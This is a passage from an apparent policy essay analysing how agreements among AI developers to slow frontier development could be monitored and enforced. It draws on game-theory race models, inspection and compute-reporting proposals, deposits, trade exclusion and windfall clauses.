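Strong penalties can leave developers worse off when the risk is low. Suppose r is 10% and a developer can slow an unsafe rival by 1.0 while slowing itself by only 0.3. Two unsafe developers would earn 69 points each per round, and two safe ones 51. But a developer that punishes an unsafe rival overtakes it, wins the whole prize and earns about 72, while the rival earns about 2. Developers that punish therefore take over, and everyone ends up with 51 instead of 69. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation. A regulator could avoid it by punishing only when the risk is high, but it may not be able to estimate the risk of a new technology until people are already using it.

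Their 2021 model avoids the need for an estimate by adding a pledge. Before the race, each developer says whether it will commit to working safely. The pledge takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that then breaks it can be punished. There are five strategies:

- An enforcer pledges, works safely if its rival has pledged too, and punishes a rival that breaks the pledge. If the rival hasn't pledged, the enforcer works unsafely.
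- A quiet pledger does the same but never punishes.
- A false pledger pledges and works unsafely anyway.
- An open racer refuses to pledge and works unsafely.
- An unpledged safe developer refuses to pledge but works safely.

When the risk is low, open racers prevail, because nobody may punish them. In the lower part of the middle zone enforcers prevail, and at higher risks unpledged safe developers do. Han (2022), in *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory*, compares this with the two simpler policies:

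| Risk of disaster (s = 1.5) | Better for the developers | No penalties | Penalties for all unsafe work | Penalties for broken pledges only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | unsafe | unsafe | too much safe work if punishment is strong and cheap | unsafe |
| 33% to 78% | safe | unsafe | less unsafe work | much less unsafe work |
| Above 78% | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Much of the improvement in the middle zone comes from the enforcers' refusal to work safely alone. At a risk of 60%, an open racer that meets an enforcer earns 31, because the enforcer races too, while two enforcers earn 51 each. Enforcers therefore do better than open racers whenever two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones, which happens above the lower threshold of 33%. This part of the result doesn't depend on the penalty, which is meant to stop false pledgers from exploiting developers that keep their word.

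The case for sparing developers that never pledged is weaker than it looks from the table, because it depends on the low-risk zone. A 30% chance of losing everything counts as low risk here only because two unsafe developers finish in two thirds of the time and, in the model, a prize is worth proportionally more the sooner it is won. If developers cared about their total earnings from one race, unsafe work would be better for both only at risks below about 1%, and the middle zone would stretch from there to 66%. The low-risk zone would also shrink if the model included harm to the public.

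### When false pledgers survive

Han and colleagues found that false pledgers can persist if punishing them sets the punisher back too much. The model's payoff formulas show why. The table gives average points per round when the risk is 60% and an enforcer slows a false pledger by 1.0. It leaves out the small deduction for making a pledge.

| Who meets whom | Punishing costs 0.3 of speed | Punishing costs 1.0 of speed |
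|---|---|---|
| Enforcer meets enforcer | 51 | 51 |
| Enforcer meets false pledger | 72 | −1 |
| False pledger meets enforcer | 2 | 22 |
| False pledger meets false pledger | 31 | 31 |

If punishing a defector slows the enforcer only a little, the enforcer gains by doing it, because it wins a prize it would otherwise have lost. The defector therefore can't hope for forgiveness, though it could if the punishment hurt everybody. If punishing brings the enforcer to a standstill, the enforcer earns slightly less than the 0.6 a pledger gets by letting the breach pass.

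A lone false pledger among enforcers earns 2 or 22, depending on the column, when it could have had 51. But while nobody breaks a pledge, enforcers and quiet pledgers earn the same, so quiet pledgers can replace enforcers by chance. False pledgers can then spread, earning 61. If punishing others lowers an enforcer's own payoff only slightly, a few new enforcers soon drive the false pledgers out again. If it lowers that payoff a lot, a lone enforcer among false pledgers earns −1 while they earn 31, so other developers have no reason to copy it.

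This gives the six developers a reason to agree in advance on who will punish a defector and at whose expense. Until a signatory has had to punish someone, the others can't tell whether it would.

### Leaving the punishment to an institution

Han and colleagues also let an outside body, such as the European Union or the United Nations, punish a developer that breaks a pledge. The punishment slows that developer without slowing the one that kept its word. This makes enforcers unnecessary and leaves four strategies.

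The results are similar. The institution suppresses risk-taking in the low-risk zone when it punishes all unsafe work, but not when it punishes only broken pledges. Halving the slowdown from 1.0 to 0.5 reduces the over-deterrence but also makes the penalty less effective in the middle zone. When s is 2, for example, a false pledger slowed by 0.5 is still faster than a safe developer.

An institution removes the problem of quiet pledgers if it punishes those who break their pledges. In the model it always does, unlike the European finance ministers, who did not punish France and Germany. The paper leaves the cost of punishing to future work.

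The institution's penalty must also be enforceable. The 2022 published version of the 2021 paper describes its pledges as closer to law-enforced regulation than to classic soft law, because they are binding and carry sanctions. Han and colleagues suggest that developers could use ordinary legal contracts to make such pledges binding. The model's favourable results don't apply to loose pledges like those in the White House Accord.

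### Rewards instead of penalties

The 2020 paper compared penalties with rewards. A developer could speed up a safe rival, for instance by sharing knowledge or staff, and lose some speed itself. If it adds g to the rival's speed at a cost of k, rewarding developers displace unsafe ones when

r > 1 − (1 + g − k)/(3s).

With g = 3, k = 1.5 and s = 1.5, the threshold falls from 78% to about 44%. If giving a reward takes away as much speed as the reward adds, the threshold doesn't change, but a penalty can work even then.

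Few developers end up giving rewards, because a safe developer that only accepts them earns more. But developers that give rewards can still displace unsafe ones before losing out to safe developers that give none. Rewards also don't suppress risk-taking when the risk is low. In the middle zone, penalties work at least as well as rewards, unless rewards require a large sacrifice from the giver and produce much more speed than the giver sacrifices. Han and colleagues therefore recommended rewards for technologies whose risk nobody can yet estimate, and strong penalties for those known to be dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products.

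### Do the assumptions fit AI developers?

In the model, an enforcer sees every breach after one round and never punishes a rival by mistake. The penalty could still deter defection if enforcers missed most breaches. When the risk is 60% and punishing does little harm to the enforcer, a lone false pledger among enforcers earns 61 points if it escapes punishment and 2 if it doesn't. The penalty, losing the race, is therefore 59 points, about six times the 10 points it gains by defecting. By the deterrence condition, an enforcer needs to catch it only about 17% of the time. But this assumes that the penalty starts when the defector is only half a step ahead, and a penalty that arrives near the end of the race may have no effect.

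Mistakes are more serious, because a signatory that others wrongly slowed would lose the whole prize.

The second doubtful assumption is that developers meet in pairs. In the model, an enforcer can work safely with a rival that has pledged and unsafely against one that hasn't. A real developer that builds one model for the whole market can't do both. If one of the six refused to pledge, the other five would have to choose between racing, which would break up their agreement, and waiting while the sixth went ahead. Han and colleagues expected the two-player results to carry over to larger groups, but left pledges among more than two developers to future work.

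The developers also meet at random, and all are equally well connected. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) modeled the race without pledges on networks in which a few developers have many connections and most have few. According to Han's overview, this greatly reduces both the conflict between what individual developers prefer and what is best for all of them, and the resulting need for regulation. It isn't clear that the AI industry resembles these networks, because although the industry is unequal, its leading companies all compete with one another.

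The assumption that the winner takes nearly everything has the largest effect on the results. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review that covers this research, notes that most models concentrate on winner-takes-all races. It adds that AI development need not be such a race if institutions favour cooperation, for example through shared safety tests. The short leads on Epoch AI's index also suggest that market income may matter more than any final prize.

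The 2019 paper examined that case by lengthening the race to a million steps, so that the prize was worth very little per round. Safe developers then did much better, and the chance of being caught became decisive because a round's income was now a lot to lose. With enough monitoring, the middle zone disappeared. A fine on sales or a ban on selling an unsafe model is therefore more promising when developers expect years of competition than when they expect one of them to win soon.

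### What people and language models do in the same race

A company's board probably doesn't copy its most successful rival in the way the model assumes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a version of the race in pairs for real stakes. The payoffs per round were again 1, 0.6, 2.4 and 2, but the prize was only 100, and the race lasted nine rounds on average. The maximum risk of disaster was 10%, 60% or 90%.

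Fernández Domingos and Han predicted less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A version of the model fitted the results best when imitation was weak and players often tried strategies at random. An analysis they had not planned in advance linked unsafe play to the rival's last move and to falling behind. The experiment included no pledges or penalties, but it is a reason not to take the exact boundaries between the zones literally.

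In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had AI language models play the race in groups of two to five. The amount of unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and it depended heavily on the model. Some models could recite the rules but failed to keep track of the race or calculate their payoffs. These results are weak evidence of how companies run by people would behave.

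### Developers that never pledge

In the 2021 model, developers can refuse to pledge without being punished, but their rivals still race against them. This satisfies the participation condition in the middle zone, because a developer earns 51 inside the agreement and 31 outside it. If pledgers kept working safely whatever others did, a developer that refused and raced openly would earn 61 at a risk of 60%, so refusing would be the better choice.

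A footnote in the paper reports similar safety outcomes when developers willing to pledge work safely in any case. But the captions of the figures it cites describe a change to the false pledgers. The payoffs suggest that the threat to race is essential.

That threat is awkward for an agreement meant to prevent a race, and Han later looked for other ways to bring developers in. *Institutional Incentives for the Evolution of Committed Cooperation* (2021) models a one-off prisoner's dilemma in which players first choose whether to join an agreement, and an institution has a limited budget for incentives. For the same budget, rewarding players who join and comply usually produces more cooperation than punishing violators, partly because rewards make joining more attractive. Spending some of the budget to encourage participation itself increases cooperation further.

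*Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* (2025) extends this to firms that have to coordinate their choice of technology, and its abstract again favours rewards. Neither paper includes a race for a large prize. A government could offer signatories public contracts or access to computing power, but the offer might have to be worth many billions of dollars to attract a developer that expected to win $1 trillion by racing alone.

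## When detection comes too late for a penalty to work

In the race model of Han and colleagues, pledgers notice a breach almost at once. A real AI developer could train a forbidden model for months before anyone outside the company noticed. By then the model might be helping to build its successor, and the other signatories might be unable to catch up.

The response window is the time between the discovery of a defection and the point when others can no longer undo the defector's lead. Whoever punishes the defector has to prove the breach and impose the penalty within that time. If this takes two months and the window is one month, a heavier penalty doesn't help, because slowing the defector down only works while others can still catch up. A court can still collect a fine later, so a late fine may deter a developer that expects to be ahead for only a few months. But a developer that expects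 to win the race for good may not expect to pay the fine at all.

The deterrence condition, p·S ≥ G, covers this case if p counts only the punishments that arrive in time. Suppose one of the six developers defects secretly and its lead becomes permanent after three months. Evaluators take six months on average to find a secret breach, with the same chance of success each month. If G is still $10 billion, the penalty has to be this large:

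| Time from discovery to punishment | Chance that the punishment arrives in time | Smallest penalty that deters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | $25 billion |
| 1 month | 28% | $35 billion |
| 2 months | 15% | $65 billion |
| 3 months or more | 0% | no penalty is enough |

### How long a paused leader stays ahead

The three months in this example are invented, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long the parties to a pause would have. In the model, two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to pause when AI can do the engineering work of AI research. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

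The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up what the leader has already discovered. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the leader halts and the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the follower catches up after

ln(1 + u)/δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month and u is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. When u is 3.9, a lead of six months takes 12 months to close. A follower that learned nothing from the leader would close it in six.

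Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that AI research runs on, keeps growing during the pause. In Gan's example it doubles every six months. A follower that starts cheating late in the pause therefore needs less time to catch up than one that starts early, even though the leader's lead has not shrunk. Catching up takes 12 months if the cheating begins at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it begins a year later, and 5.7 months if it begins two years later. Gan calls this catch-up time a response window too, but he counts it from the start of the secret advance, so the time needed to discover the advance reduces the time left to respond.

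### Will both countries pay for enough monitoring?

In Gan's game, the leader proposes an amount of monitoring, m, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower refuses, the two countries race. If it accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then choose at the same time whether to pause or secretly advance. If only one advances, inspectors discover it at an average rate of m findings a month. If they discover it in time, the other country restarts its programme and the two race. Otherwise the cheat gets away with it. The countries play this game only once, so neither has future cooperation to lose.

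Let C be what a country earns if both pause, D what it earns if it cheats successfully, and R what it earns in a race. If w is the time within which inspectors must discover the cheat, they fail to do so with probability e^(−m·w). Cheating doesn't pay if

m ≥ ln[(D − R)/(C − R)] / w.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. If each unit of m costs a country k, it will pay for no more than (C − R)/k units, because beyond that it would rather race. The agreement can hold only if the amount needed is no larger than the amount both countries will pay for:

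ln[(D − R)/(C − R)] / w ≤ (C − R)/k.

This has the same form as the two limits on a fine, one set by a participation condition and the other by a deterrence condition.

In the example, C is 2.5, D is 3.2, R is 1.0 and k is 27, in arbitrary units. A country that waits while its rival gets ahead earns 0.6, so it prefers to race once it discovers a cheat. The left side of the condition is then 0.383/w and the right side is 0.056. The two sides are equal when w is 6.89 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls to that level 18.9 months into the pause.

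| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings per month needed to deter | Payoff from cooperating, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, each country gets less from cooperating than the 1.0 it would get from a race. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither country would pay for them.

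At first, surprisingly little monitoring is enough to remove the profit from cheating: 0.032 findings a month. But at that rate, inspectors would take 31 months on average to discover a cheat, and a country that cheated anyway would succeed before inspectors discovered it 68% of the time. To reduce this to 10%, the countries would need 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what they would pay for.

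Gan also varied the terms of the agreement:

| Change to the example | Shortest workable catch-up time, in months | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors confirm it | 5.44 | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never holds |
| A country needs one month to respond | 7.89 | 14.8 |
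| A country needs two months to respond | 8.89 | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable to both countries. The pause in the example lasts 36 months, and from 31.8 months on it would end before a cheat could catch up, so that figure isn't a breakdown. The last two rows matter most for designing penalties, since each month spent responding shortens the agreement by about four months.

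### How far to trust the dates

These dates are not forecasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* is a preprint by a single economist, Gan, who chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration. The speeds come mostly from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model covers two governments and leaves out false findings, which greatly weaken the case for fines.

Some of the results depend heavily on the model's assumptions. The game assumes a 40% chance that a race ends in catastrophe, but the scenario's own figures imply 80%. At 80%, a country that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The agreement then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. The model also assumes that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier, but in Gan's calibration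 the leader would restart on schedule and still finish first.

The shrinking catch-up time is a more robust result, because it depends only on growing compute and a rival that does some research of its own. It should apply to companies as well. Developers that agreed to slow down would presumably keep buying chips, so a secret training run in the second year of the agreement would get further in a month than one in the first. A response procedure that was fast enough when they signed could become too slow even if everyone kept the agreement.

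### When rivals are only weeks apart

The leading AI developers are much closer together than Gan's two countries. For a follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion, his formula for the catch-up time is

(1/γ) · ln[1 + (1 − e^(−γL)) · e^(−γd)],

where L is the follower's lag in months, d is the number of months since the pause began, and γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, about 0.058. If L is seven weeks, the median time that a model stayed on top of Epoch AI's index, the follower catches up in 6.4 weeks at the start of the pause and 3.3 weeks a year later. Diffusion would make both times shorter.

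With Gan's payoffs, deterring this follower takes about eight times as much monitoring as in the main example. Inspectors would have to discover a cheat in an average of four months instead of 31, and the parties would agree to this only if monitoring cost about a fifth as much. A cost that low may be realistic for companies, since evaluators can get into an American developer's offices more easily than into a foreign government's data centres.

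However, a developer that secretly makes up seven weeks has only caught up with its rival. Gan therefore asks how large a lead would decide a race between rivals that start out equal. The table shows how long a secret programme would need to build such a lead.

| Lead that decides the race | Time needed at the start of the pause | Time needed a year later | Last month in which the agreement holds |
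|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.0 months | 3.3 months | never holds |
| 9 months | 9.0 months | 5.1 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.0 months | 7.0 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 18.0 months | 11.2 months | 22.8 |

If a lead of a few weeks could decide the race, almost no procedure for punishing defectors would be fast enough.

A lead may also improve a developer's odds without guaranteeing a win. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by 2.5. A lab that is a year ahead of both rivals then has a 55% chance of winning, compared with 33% if all three are level. A seven-week lead raises the chance to 36%, so if winning is worth $1 trillion, that lead is worth about $27 billion. Gan chose the 2.5 figure, rather than measuring it, so that racing labs in the model would spend half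 their compute on making models more capable.

He concludes that a voluntary pledge on speed would not hold in this model. Each lab counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates, and it hopes to win the prize at the others' expense. A lab would accept another month of delay only if that month reduced the danger 33 times as much as would justify the delay for all three labs together. If one lab slowed to the pace that is best for all three, the other two would slow down only a little, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, compared with 6% if all three slowed to that pace.

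Each of these labs chooses its speed once and can't react to the others, which makes cooperation look harder than it may be. Fudenberg and Koh modeled two firms that can react to each other, and found that racing and pacing can both be self-sustaining when the danger is moderate, but that joint racing can't be when the danger is high.

### Agreements that give a defector less of a lead

If breaking the agreement barely improves a developer's chance of winning, the others can afford to discover the breach late. Suppose each of the six has a one in six chance of winning the race while all comply, and the chance of a catastrophe that ruins everyone is 5%. A defection raises the chance of catastrophe to 20% and the defector's chance of winning, if there is no catastrophe, by x. Complying is the better choice if

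0.95 × 1/6 ≥ 0.80 × (1/6 + x),

which means that x can be at most about three percentage points. Below that level, a defector loses more from the added danger than it gains from the lead, and no penalty is necessary. By this standard, the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the smallest rise in its chance of winning.

AI chips could be built to keep that rise small. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider international agreements based on chips with an extra, tamper-resistant processor. In one kind of agreement, the processor lets a chip's owner prove what the chip has been used for, so a country that decides to defect still has all its chips and can start racing that day. In another kind, the chips enforce the agreed rules, so the defector first has to tamper with many chips or make new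 ones, and the other countries may notice while it is still preparing.

Inspectors would do part of the checking at the factory. If they take apart one in every thousand finished chips, their chance of finding at least one of n doctored chips is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 63% for 1,000 doctored chips and more than 99% for 5,000. A defector that needs thousands of doctored chips for a secret training run would therefore probably be detected before the run began. The test is nearly useless against a defector that wants to copy a finished model out of the system, because a single doctored chip might be enough.

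The obstacle is time, because governments would have to agree on a design that none of them suspects of hiding a back door, monitor its production, and keep track of the powerful chips that lack the processor. Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could be scaled up fairly quickly, but high confidence in it would take longer. Developers that want to pace each other in 2027 will have to rely on people and records instead.

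### Evaluators inside the company

An outsider who works in a developer's offices could notice a forbidden training run within days. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they have roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

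Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture from evaluators because they may also work for its competitors. Even METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the six evaluators find. Neither restriction should make it much harder to catch a breach of a pacing agreement. Evaluators can tell that a company is training a larger model than it promised without knowing how the model is built.

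What they may tell others matters more, because the other signatories can't respond to a breach they haven't heard of. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and company practices. It can demand redactions in a few narrow categories set in advance, but METR may publicly call a redaction unjustified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that Anthropic regards information about its compute and training as commercially sensitive. That information would show whether a developer was keeping to an agreed pace, so a pacing agreement would have to stop developers from redacting it.

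METR is the only evaluator with this level of access. Others, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over what evaluators could publish, and that both companies choose their own evaluators. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks developers have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

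METR had asked for private interviews with staff and for timely publication. A pacing agreement could go further and require evaluators to alert the other signatories within a fixed number of days. A direct alert would be faster than a published report, and it could describe the breach without revealing details that help competitors.

### Regular accounts of how developers use their chips

Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies publish how they divide their compute between uses. A company would log every job that runs on its chips and sort the jobs into those that help make models more capable and those that don't, such as serving customers or checking for misuse. It might publish the totals every two weeks, and an independent auditor would verify them. In an invented example, 64% of a company's compute goes to improving capabilities before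 it agrees to slow down, and about 20% afterwards.

Reports every two weeks would suit rivals that are seven weeks apart. A breach would show up in the figures within two weeks, and if the audit took another two, the other signatories would know after four weeks at most. If a follower needed 6.4 weeks to catch up, they would then have about two and a half weeks to respond. In that time they could stop supplying a defector or reject its next release, if they had agreed on the procedure beforehand, but they could hardly complete a lawsuit.

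The reports also limit how fast a hidden programme can go. Dean and Larsen admit their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think further measures could keep the error to about 6%, even if companies try hard to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, a developer that had promised to use no more than 15% for capabilities could secretly use 21%. If research speed rises with the square root of compute, as Gan assumes, its research would go about 18% faster than allowed. It would take a year to gain about two months on its rivals, and the auditors would have more than 20 chances to catch it in that time.

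A false report could bring a penalty. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first include the reports in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later move them to financial statements or another channel with real liability. A chief executive who risked liability for a wrong figure would have a reason to find out whether anyone in the company was hiding work.

In a post about the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" by a year. They expect that year to be too short to make AI safe and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

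### Waiting before a new model helps to build the next one

A third approach is to slow down AI self-improvement, which could make a lead permanent. In November 2026, Amodei included a speed limit on it among his five principles for legislation. Anthropic also adopted a small version as an experiment, under which it won't use a model that advances the frontier for research on making future models more capable during the first 14 days after training. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026).

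Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait for each generation of models hopelessly inadequate. If models reached a critical level after six more generations, as he supposes, the waits would total 12 weeks. Waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, giving evaluators far more time to examine each model and to discover a developer that wasn't waiting.

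But a longer wait also gives developers more to gain from cheating. A developer that secretly ignores a 14-day rule gains at most two weeks per model generation, compared with up to three months under a 90-day rule. Outsiders can't see the violation, because the company releases no product and its engineers just start using the new model early. A long waiting period therefore depends on inspection more than a short one does. The logs that Dean and Larsen propose could help by recording which model handled each job inside the company.

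A waiting period can also backfire if it binds only some competitors. Gan tested a rule under which a leading country's researchers could use only models some months old. On its own, the rule reduced the danger from that country's AI. But when a foreign follower kept racing, the overall chance of catastrophe rose from 80% to 87%, because the rule slowed the leader most in the late, dangerous stages, where the follower caught up. A monthly ceiling on risk raised the chance to 97%. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines such ceilings for a single lab.

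Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reaches a similar conclusion without using the model. He thinks that making AI safe would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and that an agreement among American developers would therefore have to lead to an international one.

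## Deposits, lost access and blocked releases as penalties

A fine deters a developer only if somebody can prove the breach and collect the money while it still matters. Signatories can remove the need to collect by depositing money in advance. They can also cut off a defector's access to chips or customers, or a government can stop it from using the model it built in breach of the commitment.

### Money handed over in advance

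In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson studied companies that depend on each other under contracts that courts can't easily enforce. He compared their arrangements to the hostages that kings once exchanged. A good hostage is someone the giver values highly but the holder has little use for. In Williamson's example, a king with two daughters he loves equally should send the plainer one, because the other king is less likely to keep her.

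For AI developers, this rules out depositing model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A rival holding them could use them in its own products, so it would profit from inventing a breach. Cash held by a trustee is safer, but the signatories still have to decide who receives a forfeited deposit. The other five developers would have a reason to accuse an honest signatory if they received the money, but if it went to a charity, they would gain nothing from the punishment and might prefer to forgive a breach. Paying the five therefore makes sense only if someone else decides whether a breach occurred.

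Gerber and Wichardt (2009), in *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, worked out how to get everyone to pay a deposit. If anyone refuses, the others get their money back and the agreement lapses. If everyone pays, each player recovers its deposit by doing what it promised. Nobody can profit from the others' restraint by staying out, because the others are then no longer bound. In the invented example, a developer that refuses ends up in a race and earns $1 billion a quarter instead of $3 billion. However, any one developer can block the whole agreement, and a developer that expects to win the race would do so.

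Cherry and McEvoy (2013) tested a deposit scheme in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*. They used a laboratory game in which each contribution helped the group but cost the contributor more than it returned. Players first chose whether to put down a deposit, which they got back only if they contributed. They contributed much more with the scheme than without it. But the experimenters held the money and saw every choice, so the result applies more directly to an open breach than to a secret one.

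For the six developers, the smallest deposit that would deter defection is the same size as the smallest fine that would. It is $20 billion if inspectors prove half of all defections and never make a mistake. The trustee can hand over a deposit within days of the finding, whereas a fine paid two years late would have to be $24 billion to deter.

A deposit also costs its owner something when nobody defects, because the developer can't spend the money on chips. Suppose the trustee pays interest 1.5 percentage points a quarter below what the developer could earn elsewhere. A deposit of $20 billion then costs it $300 million a quarter, well below the $2 billion it gains from the agreement. A developer stays in the agreement if

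(e + 0.015)·F ≤ 2,

where F is the deposit in billions of dollars and e is the chance of losing it by mistake. If e is 5%, any deposit between $22 billion and $31 billion works. For a fine, the upper limit was $40 billion. No deposit works once e passes about 7.1%, compared with 8.3% for a fine.

Some developers could easily pay a $20 billion deposit. Alphabet held about $95 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2024. A younger company with annual sales of $65 billion would have to set aside almost four months' sales while also paying for data centres. It could pledge its own shares instead. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal policy group, calls Anthropic "a trillion-dollar company" (Common Dreams, 2026), and $20 billion is 2% of that. If a breach made the company more valuable, the forfeited shares would be worth more too. But if the developer also thinks defecting has a 5% chance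 of bringing a permanent lead worth $1 trillion, G rises to $60 billion and the deposit to $120 billion.

A promise to pay is a poor substitute for a deposit. American law requires coal companies to post bonds for restoring the land they mine, but many states let large companies guarantee the cost themselves. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these guarantees outstanding.

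### Shutting a defector out

Signatories can also share something valuable and exclude anyone who breaks the agreement. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists benefits that AI developers could share, such as incident reports, alignment methods and computing power for safety tests. A developer that gained $10 billion by breaking the agreement could lose all of these and still be far ahead. Excluding it may also be dangerous, since a developer that no longer hears about its rivals' accidents is more likely to repeat them.

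Losing customers is a harsher penalty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. They also banned members from buying these chemicals from countries outside the treaty, and later from selling to them. As more countries joined, outsiders had fewer trading partners, and eventually every member of the United Nations joined. Applying the ban cost members little, because it also protected their manufacturers from cheaper competitors abroad. Members were more lenient with Russia, which belonged to the treaty but missed the 1996 deadline for ending production. They restricted its exports of the chemicals, while donors paid to close its factories.

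William Nordhaus applied the idea to carbon emissions in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members of a club would keep their carbon price above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and simulated tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club held together if it cut emissions by more than a minimal amount. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of a few per cent brought in nearly every region. At $100 a ton, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

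A similar club for AI would need a much higher levy. If a developer with quarterly sales of $16 billion gained $10 billion by staying out, its sales would be at least $26 billion, and the levy would have to take 38% of them to cancel the gain. Nordhaus's small tariffs work because a carbon price of $25 a ton costs a country only a small part of its income. A pacing agreement would cost a developer a much larger share, so it resembles his case of a $100 carbon price.

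Suppliers of computing power could act faster than governments, within a day if their contracts allow it. If the defector rents half of its chips and its suppliers cut it off, it would lose about $8 billion in sales a quarter, or $20 billion over seven and a half months. Its profit would fall by less, because it would no longer pay rent on those chips. But each supplier would also lose a large customer, and may look for an excuse to keep supplying it. A developer with its own data centres, such as Google or Meta, would be much harder to hurt.

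Exclusion could also work through membership of an official body. Observer's *Why Clarity, Not Control, Will Define the Global Race to Govern A.I* (2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis for an American standards body like FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices securities firms under government supervision. Developers would submit their models for review voluntarily at first, but review would later become a condition of entering the market. FINRA can expel a firm from the industry, which is far worse for a profitable firm than most fines.

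### Making the prize smaller

A developer that expects to win the race for good may not care about a deposit or a few lost customers. Its rivals can weaken the temptation beforehand if everyone agrees to share the prize. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise to donate part of any extremely large future profits. The rate would work like an income tax, with brackets that depend on the size of the world economy:

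| Annual profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company donates |
|---|---|
| up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company that earns $5 trillion when world output is $268 trillion donates $488 billion, slightly less than a tenth of its earnings. These rates would hardly affect a race for $1 trillion, because a winner that earned the whole trillion in one year, with world output at roughly $120 trillion, would owe about $9 billion.

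Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied larger pledges. They added the clause to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner donates, and let d be the share of the prize's value that a company loses when the money goes to good causes instead of itself. The pledge multiplies enmity, the dislike of losing to a rival, by

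(1 − τ)/(1 − τd).

Without a pledge, a leader 0.3 points ahead with the maximum enmity of 1 accepts a 70% chance of disaster. Its expected payoff is 0.3 and its rivals get nothing. If everyone has pledged 80% of the prize and d is 0.4, enmity falls to 0.29, which is less than the lead, so the leader takes every precaution. The leader's expected payoff rises to 0.68 and each rival's to 0.48. In this model, developers rarely want to back out of the clause after they learn who is ahead.

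The pledge also reduces the gain from defecting. Winning is now worth only 0.2 of the prize more than losing, instead of the whole prize, so a 5% chance of the $1 trillion prize adds $10 billion to G instead of $50 billion. In Bova and colleagues' design, the clause takes effect only if every competitor signs. The clause's main weakness is that the winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and keep the money. O'Keefe and colleagues also worry about loopholes and creative accounting.

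### Blocking the model itself

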